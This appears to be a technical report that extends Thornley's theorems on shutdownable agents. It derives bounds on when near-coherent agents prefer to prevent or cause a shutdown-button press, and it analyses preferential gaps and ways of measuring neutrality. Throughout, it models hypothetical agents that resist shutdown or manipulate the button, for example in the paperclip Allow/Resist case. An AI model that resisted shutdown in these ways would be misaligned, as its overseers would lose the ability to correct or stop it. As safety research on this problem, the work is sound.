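The rule as a whole departs further from expected utility than the four choices do. By the same formula, the agent is indifferent between a certain $3,000 and a 93.7% chance of $4,000. Exact reduction would therefore make a 50% chance of $3,000 as good as a 46.8% chance of $4,000, but the agent treats it as equal to only a 40.3% chance. Its ε is at least 0.066, more than three times the figure from the four choices. Estimating ε from a handful of choices may therefore underestimate it.

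### The bound for a shutdown button

The following derivation is this report's own, because Chambers and Echenique do not discuss shutdown. It keeps the First Theorem's other assumptions and treats trajectories that differ only in an attempt at manipulation as the same. Let D = u(U) − u(P), where U is the unpressed lottery, P is the pressed lottery, and u gives a lottery's score. Suppose the agent prefers U, so D is positive.

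Prevent and Leave are both mixtures of U and P. Exact reduction would give Prevent a score of (1 − f)u(U) + f·u(P) and Leave a score of (1 − g)u(U) + g·u(P). The first is higher by (g − f)D. Under the relaxed axiom, each of the true scores can be off by less than ε, and in the worst case the errors work against each other. Hence

u(Prevent) − u(Leave) > (g − f)D − 2ε.

The agent is therefore certain to prefer Prevent to Leave whenever (g − f)D is at least 2ε. The same calculation, with h − g in place of g − f, applies to an agent that prefers P to U and considers Cause. If we assume the relaxed form of Independence instead of ε-Reduction, the threshold rises from 2ε to 8ε, because the error for a mixture of two lotteries can then be up to 4ε.

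Suppose the probability of a press is 0.9 under Leave and 0.1 under Prevent, and ε is 0.02. The requirement is 0.8 × D ≥ 0.04, so D = 0.05 is enough. An agent whose preference for staying on is worth only one twentieth of the distance between its worst and best trajectories will still prefer to manipulate the button. The table gives the smallest D that guarantees this in other cases.

| Shift in the chance of a press (g − f) | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.066 |
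|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.165 |
| 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | no guarantee |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

In the cases without a guarantee, D would have to exceed 1, which is impossible because scores run from 0 to 1. For example, if ε is 0.02 and Prevent shifts the probability by 0.01, D would have to be 4.

The theorem weakens gradually with ε when measured by the agent's incentive. An agent can fail to prefer Prevent only if (g − f)D is below 2ε, and this bound shrinks to zero with ε. For any fixed button and any fixed preference about it, the conclusion still holds if ε is small enough. But the relaxed version does not cover every slight preference and tiny shift, as the exact theorem does, because for any positive ε some of them make (g − f)D smaller than 2ε.

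However, the lack of a guarantee is not evidence that an agent is safe. The agent with estimated human probability weights has an ε of at least 0.066, yet in a choice between two single trajectories it prefers Prevent even when the shift is only 0.01. The agent that squared its probabilities shows that the theorem's conclusion can also fail. On a scale from 0 to 10 facts, it gives U a score of 0.75 and P a score of about 0.71, so D is 0.043. Under the averaging rule, cutting the chance of a press from 90% to 50% is therefore worth 0.017, far below 2ε, which is at least 0.11.

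### How much the bound covers

The shutdown bound does not depend on the number of possible trajectories, because D compares the agent's own scores for U and P as whole lotteries. An evaluator may not have those scores. Scoring individual trajectories and averaging them is easier and gives the values of U and P under the expected-utility function ℓ, but the error then depends on how many trajectories are possible. With ten trajectories and ε = 0.02, the error bound of 9ε on each score raises the required D from 0.05 to 0.45.

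A result from pure mathematics improves on this considerably. In *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2018) study functions whose value at a mixture of two points exceeds the average of their values by at most a fixed amount. They calculate how large such a function can be if it is zero at every corner of its domain. Both u − ℓ and ℓ − u meet this description, with ε as the fixed amount, so the error for ten trajectories is at most 3.4ε, and the required D falls to about 0.17.

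This is because one can pair outcomes off as in a knockout tournament, where the number of rounds grows much more slowly than the number of players. For a thousand trajectories, the error is at most about 10ε, compared with 999ε from mixing them in one at a time, and the required D is about 0.5. For a million, the error is at most about 20ε and the required D is almost exactly 1, so the bound guarantees a preference for Prevent only if U is nearly the best possible outcome and P nearly the worst.

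The choice of scale is a separate difficulty, because D is a fraction of the distance between the agent's worst and best trajectories. Suppose trajectories range from 0 to 1,000 facts, with scores in proportion, and a press would leave the agent with 10 fewer facts. D is then 0.01. Even if a press were certain without Prevent and impossible with it, the expected gain from Prevent would be only 0.01, and with ε = 0.02 the guarantee requires 0.04. If the agent could always find one more fact, there would be no best trajectory, so the scale would be undefined.

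An evaluator can get around this by applying the theorem to a narrower set of trajectories, such as those that differ by at most 10 facts, and using the best and worst trajectories in that set. But the evaluator must then measure ε again on that set. An error of 0.02 on the wide scale equals 20 facts, twice the whole range of the narrow scale, so ε can be small overall even if the choices about the button involve large violations.

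The bound also assumes that violations do not grow with the stakes. Chambers and Echenique extend their approach to choices where the probabilities are not given, and find that it cannot bring every rule near expected utility. They work through one exception, maxmin expected utility, in which an agent has a set of possible probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable of them. Under this rule, the violation grows in proportion to the stakes.

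In an example worked out here, such an agent values U at 100 more than P. It thinks the chance of no press is between 40% and 60% under Leave, and between 30% and 90% under Prevent. At the midpoints, Prevent is better, at 60% to Leave's 50%. At the lowest probabilities, Leave gains 40 and Prevent gains 30, so the agent leaves the button alone. Doubling that difference in value between U and P doubles both gains, so the choice stays the same. The agent falls outside Thornley's framework, which gives each action a single probability of a press. But its restraint depends entirely on doubt about whether manipulation would work. If Prevent guaranteed at least a 50% chance of no press, the agent would choose it.

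The bound allows an error of ε in Independence, but its other assumptions must hold exactly. Getting from the preference to behaviour still requires Thornley's assumption that the agent never chooses a dispreferred action, which an agent with noisy choices might violate. Without Completeness and Transitivity, the scores may not even exist. An agent with a preferential gap may have no gamble that it ranks equal to U, and an agent with cyclic preferences may rank U equal to two different gambles while preferring one of them to the other. In either case, D has no definite value, so the inequality cannot be stated.

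## Slightly violating Transitivity: thresholds, cycles and the Second Theorem

An agent that violates Transitivity may have no utility function, but the Second Theorem can still be relaxed because its proof works directly with preferences.

### Where the proof uses Transitivity

Suppose an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, and prefers X⁺ to X. The theorem's conclusion is that it also prefers X⁺ to Y. By Completeness, the agent must be indifferent between X and Y, so it weakly prefers each to the other. The rest of the proof uses Transitivity twice:

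1. The agent weakly prefers X⁺ to X, and X to Y. By Transitivity, it weakly prefers X⁺ to Y.
2. Suppose it also weakly preferred Y to X⁺. Since it weakly prefers X to Y, Transitivity would make it weakly prefer X to X⁺. But it prefers X⁺ to X, so this is impossible.

The agent therefore strictly prefers X⁺ to Y. Thornley takes this step from the economist Amartya Sen, and the other three parts of the theorem follow in the same way.

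Both uses of Transitivity rely on the indifference between X and Y, so chaining strict preferences alone is not enough. For example, a fact-finding agent might prefer more facts to fewer between trajectories of equal length, and weakly prefer each trajectory to the other in all 36 different-length pairs. Its preferences are complete and its strict preferences are transitive, but it has no preference about when to shut down. This would be impossible under the theorem if its weak preferences were also transitive.

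Cycles of strict preferences violate Transitivity in a different way. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has a preference between every pair. If the three options involve shutdown at different times, the cycle gives the agent more reasons to interfere with its button. To be neutral about shutdown, an agent must be able to lack a preference between X and Y and between Y and Z while still preferring X to Z.

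### Preferences with a threshold

Missing preferences of this kind arise if an agent can't detect small differences. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, allowed indifference to be intransitive and showed that a class of such preferences, called *semiorders*, is substantially equivalent to having a utility function with a just noticeable difference. Below that difference, the agent has no preference.

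Suppose the fact-finding agent prefers one trajectory to another exactly when the first contains more than t extra facts, whatever their lengths. With t = 1, the agent lacks a preference between 3 and 4 facts but prefers 5 facts to 3. The table, calculated for this report, shows what happens as t rises.

| Threshold t | Different-length pairs without a preference (of 36) | Preferences lost at each length (of 15) |
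|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 5 |
| 2 | 24 | 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 |
| 4 | 34 | 14 |
| 5 | 36 | 15 |

The agent with t = 1 lacks a preference in 16 different-length pairs, 10 more than the exact theorem allows for an agent with all its same-length preferences. In exchange, it gives up 10 same-length preferences, five at each length. The exchange is one for one in every row. An agent that lacks a preference in all 36 different-length pairs no longer cares how many facts it finds.

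Violating Transitivity doesn't even give the agent a better trade-off. A coherent agent that treats 0 and 1 facts as equal, 2 and 3 as equal, and 4 and 5 as equal lacks a preference in 12 different-length pairs and loses three preferences at each length. Six of those 12 pairs have equal numbers of facts, so this agent also loses one same-length preference for each additional different-length pair in which it lacks a preference. The same one-for-one trade-off holds for any agent that compares trajectories by facts alone, because such an agent treats a short trajectory and a long one exactly as it would treat two of the same length.

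A threshold also doesn't remove an existing preference about length. If the agent values running for longer as much as seven extra facts, then at t = 1 it prefers every long trajectory to every short one, because even the smallest advantage is worth two facts, which exceeds the threshold.

A weaker version of the Second Theorem still holds for threshold agents. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki 2010) lists semitransitivity among the conditions that define a semiorder. Semitransitivity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then for any D it prefers A to D or D to C. If an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, but prefers X⁺ to X and X⁺⁺ to X⁺, semitransitivity implies that it prefers X⁺⁺ to Y or Y to X. It doesn't prefer Y to X, so it must prefer X⁺⁺ to Y.

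After one noticeable improvement to X, the agent may therefore still have no preference between it and Y, but after two in a row it must prefer the improved option. The agent also prefers to Y any option whose utility exceeds that of X by more than 2t. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences form a semiorder exactly when some utility function with a fixed threshold describes them. The bound of 2t therefore applies to any semiorder on a finite set, and it shrinks to zero as t does. If the agent only compares whole numbers of facts, the theorem's original conclusion still holds for any threshold below 1.

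A threshold also interferes with the First Theorem when the agent chooses between lotteries. Suppose the agent judges a lottery by its expected number of facts, has a threshold of t = 1, and expects 5 more facts if the button stays unpressed. If Prevent cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 40%, the agent gains only 0.5 expected facts and has no preference between Prevent and Leave. This violates Better Chances, because the agent prefers the unpressed outcome but does not prefer a slightly higher chance of it. The agent prefers Prevent once the reduction in the chance of a press exceeds 20 percentage points.

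### Small steps that add up

Luce's best-known example involves 401 cups of coffee. The first contains one cube of sugar and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. Someone who prefers one cube to five will not taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between the cups in each neighbouring pair but prefer the first cup to the last.

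The fact-finding agent with t = 1 can go down a similar staircase. It lacks a preference between each trajectory and the next in this sequence: short with 5 facts, long with 4, short with 3, long with 2, short with 1, long with none. Each step changes the time of shutdown and loses one fact, which is too little for the agent to notice. But the agent prefers the short trajectory with 5 facts to the long one with none. An agent that settled every missing preference by taking the next option would give up all 5 facts without ever choosing an option it disprefers.

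The same thing can happen with the button. In the lottery example, five actions that each cut the chance of a press by 10 percentage points would take it from 50% to zero. Each is worth 0.5 expected facts, which is below the threshold, but together they are worth 2.5. The agent would choose a single action that had the same total effect. It has no preference for or against each small action, so whether it disables the button in stages depends on how it breaks ties.

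Some ways of breaking ties turn the missing preferences into cycles. Suppose the agent takes the trajectory with more facts if the difference is more than one, and otherwise takes the shorter trajectory. It has three options:

- A gives 3 facts and ends after one timestep.
- B gives 4 facts and ends after two.
- C gives 5 facts and ends after three.

The agent chooses A over B and B over C because the first option in each pair is shorter, but it chooses C over A because C has two more facts. Psychologists call this type of rule a lexicographic semiorder. Here it produces a cycle in which every choice is about when to shut down, so the agent loses the neutrality the threshold gave it.

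Researchers also dispute whether fixed thresholds exist. Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, argue that judgements of very similar stimuli are probabilistic, since a person shown the same pair repeatedly will sometimes call them the same and sometimes different. A match must therefore be defined in terms of probabilities. On the standard definition, two stimuli match if each is judged the greater half the time, and a chain of matches then need not lead to a mismatch. In Dzhafarov and Perry's experiments, people adjusted one stimulus until it matched another, and no chains like that of the coffee cups appeared. Luce later came to doubt his original assumption.

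Dzhafarov and Perry limit their claim to perception, and a person may notice an extra cent without caring about it. But their point about definitions applies to any agent that chooses probabilistically. Suppose an agent takes the trajectory with d extra facts with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so that it picks one extra fact 73% of the time and two extra facts 88% of the time. If "no preference" means an even split, this agent lacks a preference in 6 of the 36 different-length pairs. If it means any split between 25–75 and 75–25, the number rises to 16, and widening the range to 10–90 raises it to 24. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases, so an evaluator who reports a threshold for it is partly reporting the test's cut-off.

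### Counting the exceptions

A threshold measures the size of a violation, so the frequency of violations has to be calculated separately. The following derivation, worked out for this report, shows how many groups of three must be exceptions to Transitivity if an agent lacks a preference in a given number of different-length pairs but keeps all its same-length preferences.

Suppose there are n short trajectories and n long ones, the agent has a strict preference between any two trajectories of the same length, and it lacks a preference in N different-length pairs. If the agent lacks a preference between a short trajectory and each of d long ones, then any two of those long ones form a triple with the short one in which the agent lacks a preference in two pairs and has one in the third. No complete and transitive ordering contains that pattern, because if the short trajectory is tied with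 both long ones, they must be tied with each other.

The short trajectory is therefore in at least d(d − 1)/2 exceptional triples. The values of d for all n short trajectories add up to N, and the sum of these terms is smallest when the values are equal, at N/n each. This gives at least N(N/n − 1)/2 exceptional triples with one short trajectory and two long ones. Starting from the long trajectories gives the same number with two short and one long, and no triple belongs to both groups. Hence

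exceptional triples ≥ N(N/n − 1).

If N = n, the bound is zero, so an agent can be neutral in n pairs without violating anything. For the fact-finding agent, n is 6, the maximum the Second Theorem allows. If the agent is neutral in all 36 pairs, the bound is 36 × 5 = 180. Only 180 triples mix the two lengths, so all of them are exceptional. If it is neutral in 18 pairs, at least 18 × 2 = 36 of the 180 triples are exceptional.

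An agent can reach that last figure exactly. It sorts trajectories into a low band, with 0 to 2 facts, and a high band, with 3 to 5, and always prefers a trajectory in the high band to one in the low band. Within a band, it prefers more facts between trajectories of the same length and lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths. It is then neutral in nine pairs per band, 18 in all, and 36 triples are exceptional. Unlike the threshold agent, it keeps every same-length preference.

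For larger n, n²(n − 1) triples mix the two lengths. If the agent is neutral in a share q of different-length pairs, the exceptional share of these triples is at least q(qn − 1)/(n − 1), which approaches q² as n grows. So for large n, q is at most about the square root of the exceptional share.

| Exceptional share of mixed-length triples | Largest neutral share of pairs, n = 100 | Largest neutral share, very large n |
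|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 10% |
| 4% | 20.4% | 20% |
| 25% | 50.3% | 50% |

The Second Theorem therefore weakens gradually as exceptions become more frequent. The permitted neutrality scales with the square root of their frequency, so cutting the exceptions a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, cuts the permitted neutrality only tenfold. An agent with few exceptions must still have preferences about shutdown in most different-length pairs, but not necessarily in the pairs it encounters.

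The count gives every triple the same weight, but an agent may face some decisions more often than others. Suppose there are 100 trajectories of each length, with 0 to 99 facts, and the agent sorts them by number of facts into ten bands of ten. It is neutral in 10% of different-length pairs, and 0.9% of the mixed-length triples are exceptional. Now suppose the only shutdown decisions it faces are between a short trajectory and a long one with one more fact. In 90 of those 99 pairs (91%), both trajectories are in the same band, so the agent is neutral. If the long trajectory always has ten more facts, the two are always in different bands, so the agent is never neutral.

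An evaluator who knew which trajectories the agent would meet could recount the exceptional triples using only those. Inside a single band, all the mixed-length triples are exceptional, so an agent that never left one band in deployment would be as far from coherent as the count allows, although it looked nearly coherent over the full set. The bound also doesn't work in the other direction, because exceptions don't guarantee neutrality. Cycles in the agent's strict preferences could produce the same number of exceptional triples.

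### Separating the ordered part from the cyclic part

We can measure how far strict preferences are from fitting a ranking by counting the fewest we must reverse to make them all fit. Computer scientists call the smallest such set the minimum feedback arc set. For the earlier agent that chose between five trajectories, this set contains one of its ten preferences, the choice of the long trajectory with no facts over the short one with 4. For choices between pairs, the Houtman-Maks index counts the remaining preferences, which already fit the ranking.

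If an agent's preferences contain few cyclic triples, some ranking agrees with them on most pairs. This follows from a theorem in *Unavoidable patterns* (Fox and Sudakov, 2008) about tournaments, in which every pair of items has a winner, as in an agent with no missing preferences. The paper proves that a tournament on n items with t cyclic triples can be made transitive by reversing at most 27√(nt) results. The bound is again a square root, and the paper shows by example that only the constant can be improved.

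Their example also uses bands. With ten bands, each containing three groups that beat one another in a circle, about 0.2% of triples are cyclic, but making the tournament transitive requires reversing about 2.2% of the results. The general bound is weak in practice because of its constant of 27, which Fox and Sudakov didn't try to optimise. One can always make a tournament transitive by reversing at most half of its results, and the bound improves on that only if fewer than about one triple in 1,900 is cyclic.

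This result is discouraging for shutdown, because an agent whose preferences are strict in every pair and contain very few cycles behaves almost everywhere like a coherent agent that is never neutral about shutdown. It therefore keeps nearly all the preferences that lead to manipulation under the First Theorem.

Finding the minimum feedback arc set is computationally hard in general. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, proposed an easier method, now known as HodgeRank, which uses the strength of each preference. It uses least squares to give each option a score, so that the differences between scores match those strengths as closely as possible. Whatever the scores can't explain is the cyclic part. If the cyclic part is large compared with the whole, no single ranking describes the preferences well.

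Jiang and colleagues stress that the cyclic part is not necessarily noise. A majority of voters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and so can one person who judges by several criteria. A trained agent that weighs factual accuracy, speed and length could have cycles that more data would not remove.

The five-trajectory agent shows how differently the two methods treat one mistake. Let the strength of each preference be the difference in facts, with the sign reversed for the mistaken choice, so that the agent prefers the long trajectory to the short one with 4 facts by a strength of 4. A calculation made for this report gives these scores:

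| Trajectory | Score without the mistake | Score with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Short, 4 facts | 2 | 0.4 |
| Short, 3 facts | 1 | 1 |
| Short, 2 facts | 0 | 0 |
| Short, 1 fact | −1 | −1 |
| Long, 0 facts | −2 | −0.4 |

The ordered part is only 23% of the total squared strength and the cyclic part is 77%, although reversing one preference in ten would remove the cycles. That mistaken preference is as strong as the agent's preferences can be, and squaring increases its weight further. It also moves the short trajectory with 4 facts below the one with 3 in the ranking, although the agent chose the one with 4.

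HodgeRank can show where the violation is, unlike the indices from consumer economics. If the strengths around a triple are consistent, they add up to zero. In this example, seven of the ten triples add up to zero and the other three add up to 8. The only pair in all three is the long trajectory and the short one with 4 facts, so the evaluator can see that the violation concerns shutdown.

The method also splits the cyclic part into a curl part, which comes from inconsistencies within triples, and a harmonic part, which comes from loops that are consistent in every triple but not as a whole. Jiang and colleagues suggest, as a rough reading, that when the curl part is large and the harmonic part small, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable and the order of distant ones is reliable. This reading fails for the five-trajectory agent, because its cyclic part is all curl but its mistake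 is between what would otherwise be its best and worst options. When an evaluator has compared every pair, there is no harmonic part, because any longer loop can be cut into triples.

A cyclic part also doesn't prove that an agent violates Transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C by a strength of 1 each, and A to C by 5, its preferences are transitive, but 11% of the total is cyclic because the first two strengths don't sum to the third.

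For an agent that is neutral about shutdown, the result depends on how the evaluator records a missing preference. Suppose the fact-finding agent has all its same-length preferences and none of the 36 others, and strengths are again differences in facts. If the evaluator enters each missing preference as a tie, with a strength of zero, half of the total is cyclic under HodgeRank. If the evaluator leaves those pairs out, as Jiang and colleagues do when a voter hasn't compared two items, the short and long trajectories form two separate rankings, each of which fits perfectly, and the cyclic part is zero. Choosing between these methods means deciding whether the agent is indifferent between short and long trajectories or has a preferential gap.

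## Preferential gaps that are narrow, local or unlimited

An agent that is indifferent between running on and shutting down stays neutral only while the two are exactly balanced. Even a small improvement to either may lead it to resist or seek shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, compares this neutrality to a knife edge. A preferential gap has some width, so an agent with one stays neutral after at least some changes to the options.

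Preferential gaps can be narrow or wide. In Thornley's example, a person lacks a preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. They prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but still lack a preference between mint with chips and pistachio. They would choose pistachio if someone added raisins to the mint. Their preferences are *locally incomplete*, because a large enough change to an option produces a preference. Preferences are *globally incomplete* if no improvement or worsening of either option produces one.

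Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and lacks a preference between every pair of different-length ones. The same-length preferences make the agent useful, and could be for facts, money or paperclips. The agent's gaps have to be global, because it would violate POST if even a huge improvement to one trajectory made the agent prefer it to one of a different length.

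### From trajectories to lotteries

In this proposal, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

A deployed agent doesn't know for certain how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries. Thornley calls two lotteries *same-length* if they give a positive probability to exactly the same set of lengths, in whatever proportions. An action with a 99% chance of early shutdown and one with a 1% chance can therefore be same-length lotteries. *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries* (POSL) restricts the agent's preferences to pairs of this kind. It follows from POST and three conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet:

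- *Negative Dominance*: if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y.
- *Acyclicity*: the agent's strict preferences never form a cycle.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: if the agent has any preferences between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it has them in the clearest cases, where one option is very likely to give a trajectory it prefers and never gives one it disprefers.

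If two lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common, POST rules out a preference between any trajectory of one and any trajectory of the other, so Negative Dominance rules out a preference between the lotteries. For lotteries that partly overlap, Thornley constructs six options whose results depend on which of three equally likely states the world is in. The table shows these options with facts in place of his dollars.

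| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

In two of the three states, each option gives one more fact than the option below it, at the same length. In the remaining state, the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference there. If an advantage in two of the three states is enough for a preference, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and so on down to F, which it prefers to A by the same reasoning. This violates Acyclicity, so the agent can't have any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries.

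Thornley notes that similar proofs work for agents that require a more certain advantage, but the cycles get longer. By this report's calculation, extending the construction to n equally likely states takes 2n options, so an agent that requires an advantage that is 99% certain needs a cycle of 200. This proof therefore does not rule out the preferences that POSL forbids in an agent whose preferences contain some very long cycles but no short ones.

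### Why a neutral agent allows shutdown

Suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to pick a free flavour for a customer who has no preference among the flavours. If the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar, the customer will refuse, whether they are indifferent between the flavours or have preferential gaps between them. Thornley calls the general condition *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts* (ILPACS). An agent that satisfies it and lacks a preference between the possible results of a lottery prefers not to incur a cost to shift probability between them. Thornley expects ordinary training to encourage this, because an agent that bribed a barista to hand it one of two identical coffees rather than the other would be wasting its user's money.

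POSL and ILPACS together imply *Neutrality*, a condition on choices that is distinct from the entropy score of the same name. Any two same-length lotteries can each be split into parts, one for each possible length. By POSL, the agent has no preference between parts with different lengths. If lottery X is at least as good as lottery Y at every length and better at one, ILPACS implies that the agent chooses X, however likely each length is. The agent therefore never accepts worse outcomes at one length, without better outcomes at another, to shift probability between lengths.

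In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can Allow shutdown or Resist it. Resisting loses the agent one paperclip but makes a longer life much more likely.

| Action | Early shutdown | Later shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, 90% | 3 paperclips, 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, 10% | 2 paperclips, 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because Allow gives it one more paperclip at both lengths.

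Thornley needs two more conditions to extend this to other cases. *Maximality* requires the agent never to choose an option when it prefers another available one, and to choose at random among the rest. *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* (ReSIC) holds in a situation if, for every way of resisting shutdown, some way of allowing it is at least as good at every length and better at one. A neutral agent that satisfies Maximality never resists where ReSIC holds. Thornley thinks ReSIC holds in almost all situations, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals.

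One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. Another is an agent that treats surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. If it expects 10 paperclips in that case instead of 2, resisting is worse at the shorter length but better at the longer one, so Neutrality does not determine the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, a neutral agent that resists uses few resources to do so, which raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%.

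The argument also requires that the agent never round small probabilities down to zero. Suppose resisting leaves a 1% chance of early shutdown and allowing shutdown leaves a 99% chance. If the agent ignores chances of 1% or less, it sees a choice between a certain long life and a certain short one. Under POST, it lacks a preference between them and chooses at random, so it sometimes resists. Making resistance worse for the agent would not help, because the gap is unlimited. Thornley argues that competent agents won't make this mistake, since an agent that assigns a length zero probability could never raise it by conditioning on evidence, and would accept terrible bets against that length. But a trained agent could make this mistake and still be accurate about nearly everything else.

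Neutrality leaves many other choices open, such as whether to give up $1 now for $3 later when shutdown might come in between. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. An agent that satisfies it has complete preferences over same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths. Thornley expects deployed agents to face only same-length lotteries, so an evaluator watching such an agent in deployment might find no gaps.

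The agent would violate Independence instead. Suppose lottery X gives an 80% chance of an early shutdown with $1 and a 20% chance of a longer life with $6. Lottery Y gives a 20% chance of the same early shutdown and an 80% chance of a longer life with $5. A neutral agent prefers X, because X pays the same as Y in the shorter life and more in the longer one. But if each lottery is mixed half and half with a longer life with $1, the longer lives average $1.83 with X and $2.78 with Y, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y.

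### Gaps of limited width

Thornley sees no reason to think that gaps have a maximum size. A trained agent could still end up with limited gaps, and this report's own calculations show how it would behave. Suppose the fact-finding agent always prefers more facts when two trajectories have the same length. When the lengths differ, it prefers one only if that one has more than w extra facts. These preferences are transitive but incomplete.

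With w = 1, the agent is neutral in 16 of the 36 different-length pairs, and with w = 5 it is neutral in all 36. These counts match those of the agent with a detection threshold, but this agent keeps every same-length preference. Incompleteness therefore removes the one-for-one trade-off between neutrality and usefulness.

A weaker form of the Second Theorem's conclusion still holds, because the agent has a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths whose numbers of facts differ by more than w. The conclusion weakens gradually as the gaps widen, but the share of neutral pairs also depends on the range of trajectories.

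| Gap width w | Neutral pairs, trajectories with 0–5 facts | Neutral pairs, trajectories with 0–99 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1% |
| 1 | 44% | 3% |
| 5 | 100% | 11% |
| 20 | 100% | 37% |
| 50 | 100% | 76% |

An evaluator who tests the agent with w = 5 on trajectories with 0 to 5 facts can't distinguish it from a POST agent. But given a choice between a long trajectory with 12 facts and a short one with 5, the agent takes the long one, because the difference of 7 is greater than w. If the agent finds one fact per timestep, it will prefer to keep running whenever it expects at least six more timesteps. A more capable agent that finds ten facts per timestep will prefer to keep running if it expects even one more, so a gap that was wide enough in testing may become too narrow as the agent improves.

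The proposal in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also depends on giving the shutdown instruction unlimited priority. To do this, it drops the Archimedean property, under which enough of a lesser good outweighs a greater one. If the instruction had a large but finite weight, a big enough task could outweigh it.

The training rule can also limit a gap. In an earlier account of his proposal, Thornley suggests running perhaps ten identical episodes and multiplying the reward in each by λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and n is how many times the agent has already chosen a trajectory of that length. Suppose there are ten episodes, λ is 0.9, and the reward before multiplying is the number of facts. The best policy then mixes the two lengths only if neither offers more than about 2.58 times as many facts as the other. If the short trajectory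 has 5 facts and the long one has 12, the best policy chooses the long one 96% of the time. If the long one has 13, the best policy always chooses it.

Rewarding the agent for the number of facts it gets, divided by the maximum available at each length, would remove this limit. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to length in a similar way, and that their agents score near the maximum on both usefulness and neutrality in simple gridworlds.

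### One exception to POST

Now suppose the gaps are unlimited except that the agent prefers the long trajectory with 3 facts to the short one with 3. If its preferences are transitive, there must be other exceptions. The agent also prefers the long trajectories with 4 and 5 facts to the long one with 3, and the short one with 3 to those with 0, 1 and 2. It therefore prefers every long trajectory with at least 3 facts to every short one with at most 3, which covers 12 of the 36 pairs of a long and a short trajectory.

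If the agent prefers the long trajectory with a facts to the short one with b, it must prefer the long trajectory in (6 − a)(b + 1) pairs, including that one. Preferring the long trajectory with 5 facts to the short one with none implies no other preferences. If the agent prefers the long one with none to the short one with 5, it must prefer the long trajectory in all 36 pairs, so it always has a reason to prevent shutdown.

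On average, the preference from one exception spreads to about 12 of the 36 pairs. With 0 to 99 facts, there are 10,000 different-length pairs, and one exception still spreads to about a quarter of them on average. So if Transitivity holds exactly, making exceptions rarer doesn't make the agent nearly neutral.

To keep the exception with 3 facts on each side from spreading to other pairs, the agent needs to violate Transitivity in only five of the 180 triples that mix the two lengths. In two of these, it prefers a better long trajectory to the long one with 3 facts, but not to the short one with 3. In the other three, it prefers the long one with 3 facts to the short one with 3, but not to a worse short one.

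The exception also undermines the proof of POSL. Negative Dominance rules out a preference between two lotteries only if the agent prefers no possible trajectory of one to any possible trajectory of the other. After the preference has spread to 12 pairs, that condition fails for any long lottery that might give at least 3 facts and any short lottery that might give at most 3. If the agent assigns some probability to every number of facts, the condition fails for every pair of long and short lotteries. The agent might still lack preferences between these lotteries, but the proof no longer shows that it does.

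### A leftover preference for staying on

A commenter on John Wentworth's post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that a stochastic learning process will almost always fail to produce suitable gaps because "the result has to be exact rather than approximate". The Allow and Resist example can show how exact the result has to be.

Suppose training has made the paperclip agent almost neutral, but it still values the longer life as much as r extra paperclips. In a simple model made for this report, the agent values resisting at r times the increase in its chance of a longer life, minus the one paperclip it gives up at either length. Resisting raises that chance by 0.8, so it is worth 0.8r − 1 paperclips more than allowing shutdown. The agent therefore resists when r exceeds 1.25.

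An ordinary paperclip maximiser has r = 2 in this model, because it makes two more paperclips in the longer life. It gains 0.6 by resisting, which matches the difference between the expected totals of 1.8 and 1.2. To stop it resisting, training has to remove only about 38% of the ordinary preference for staying on. But if resisting loses the agent 0.01 paperclips, it resists whenever r exceeds 0.0125, and training has to remove more than 99% of that preference.

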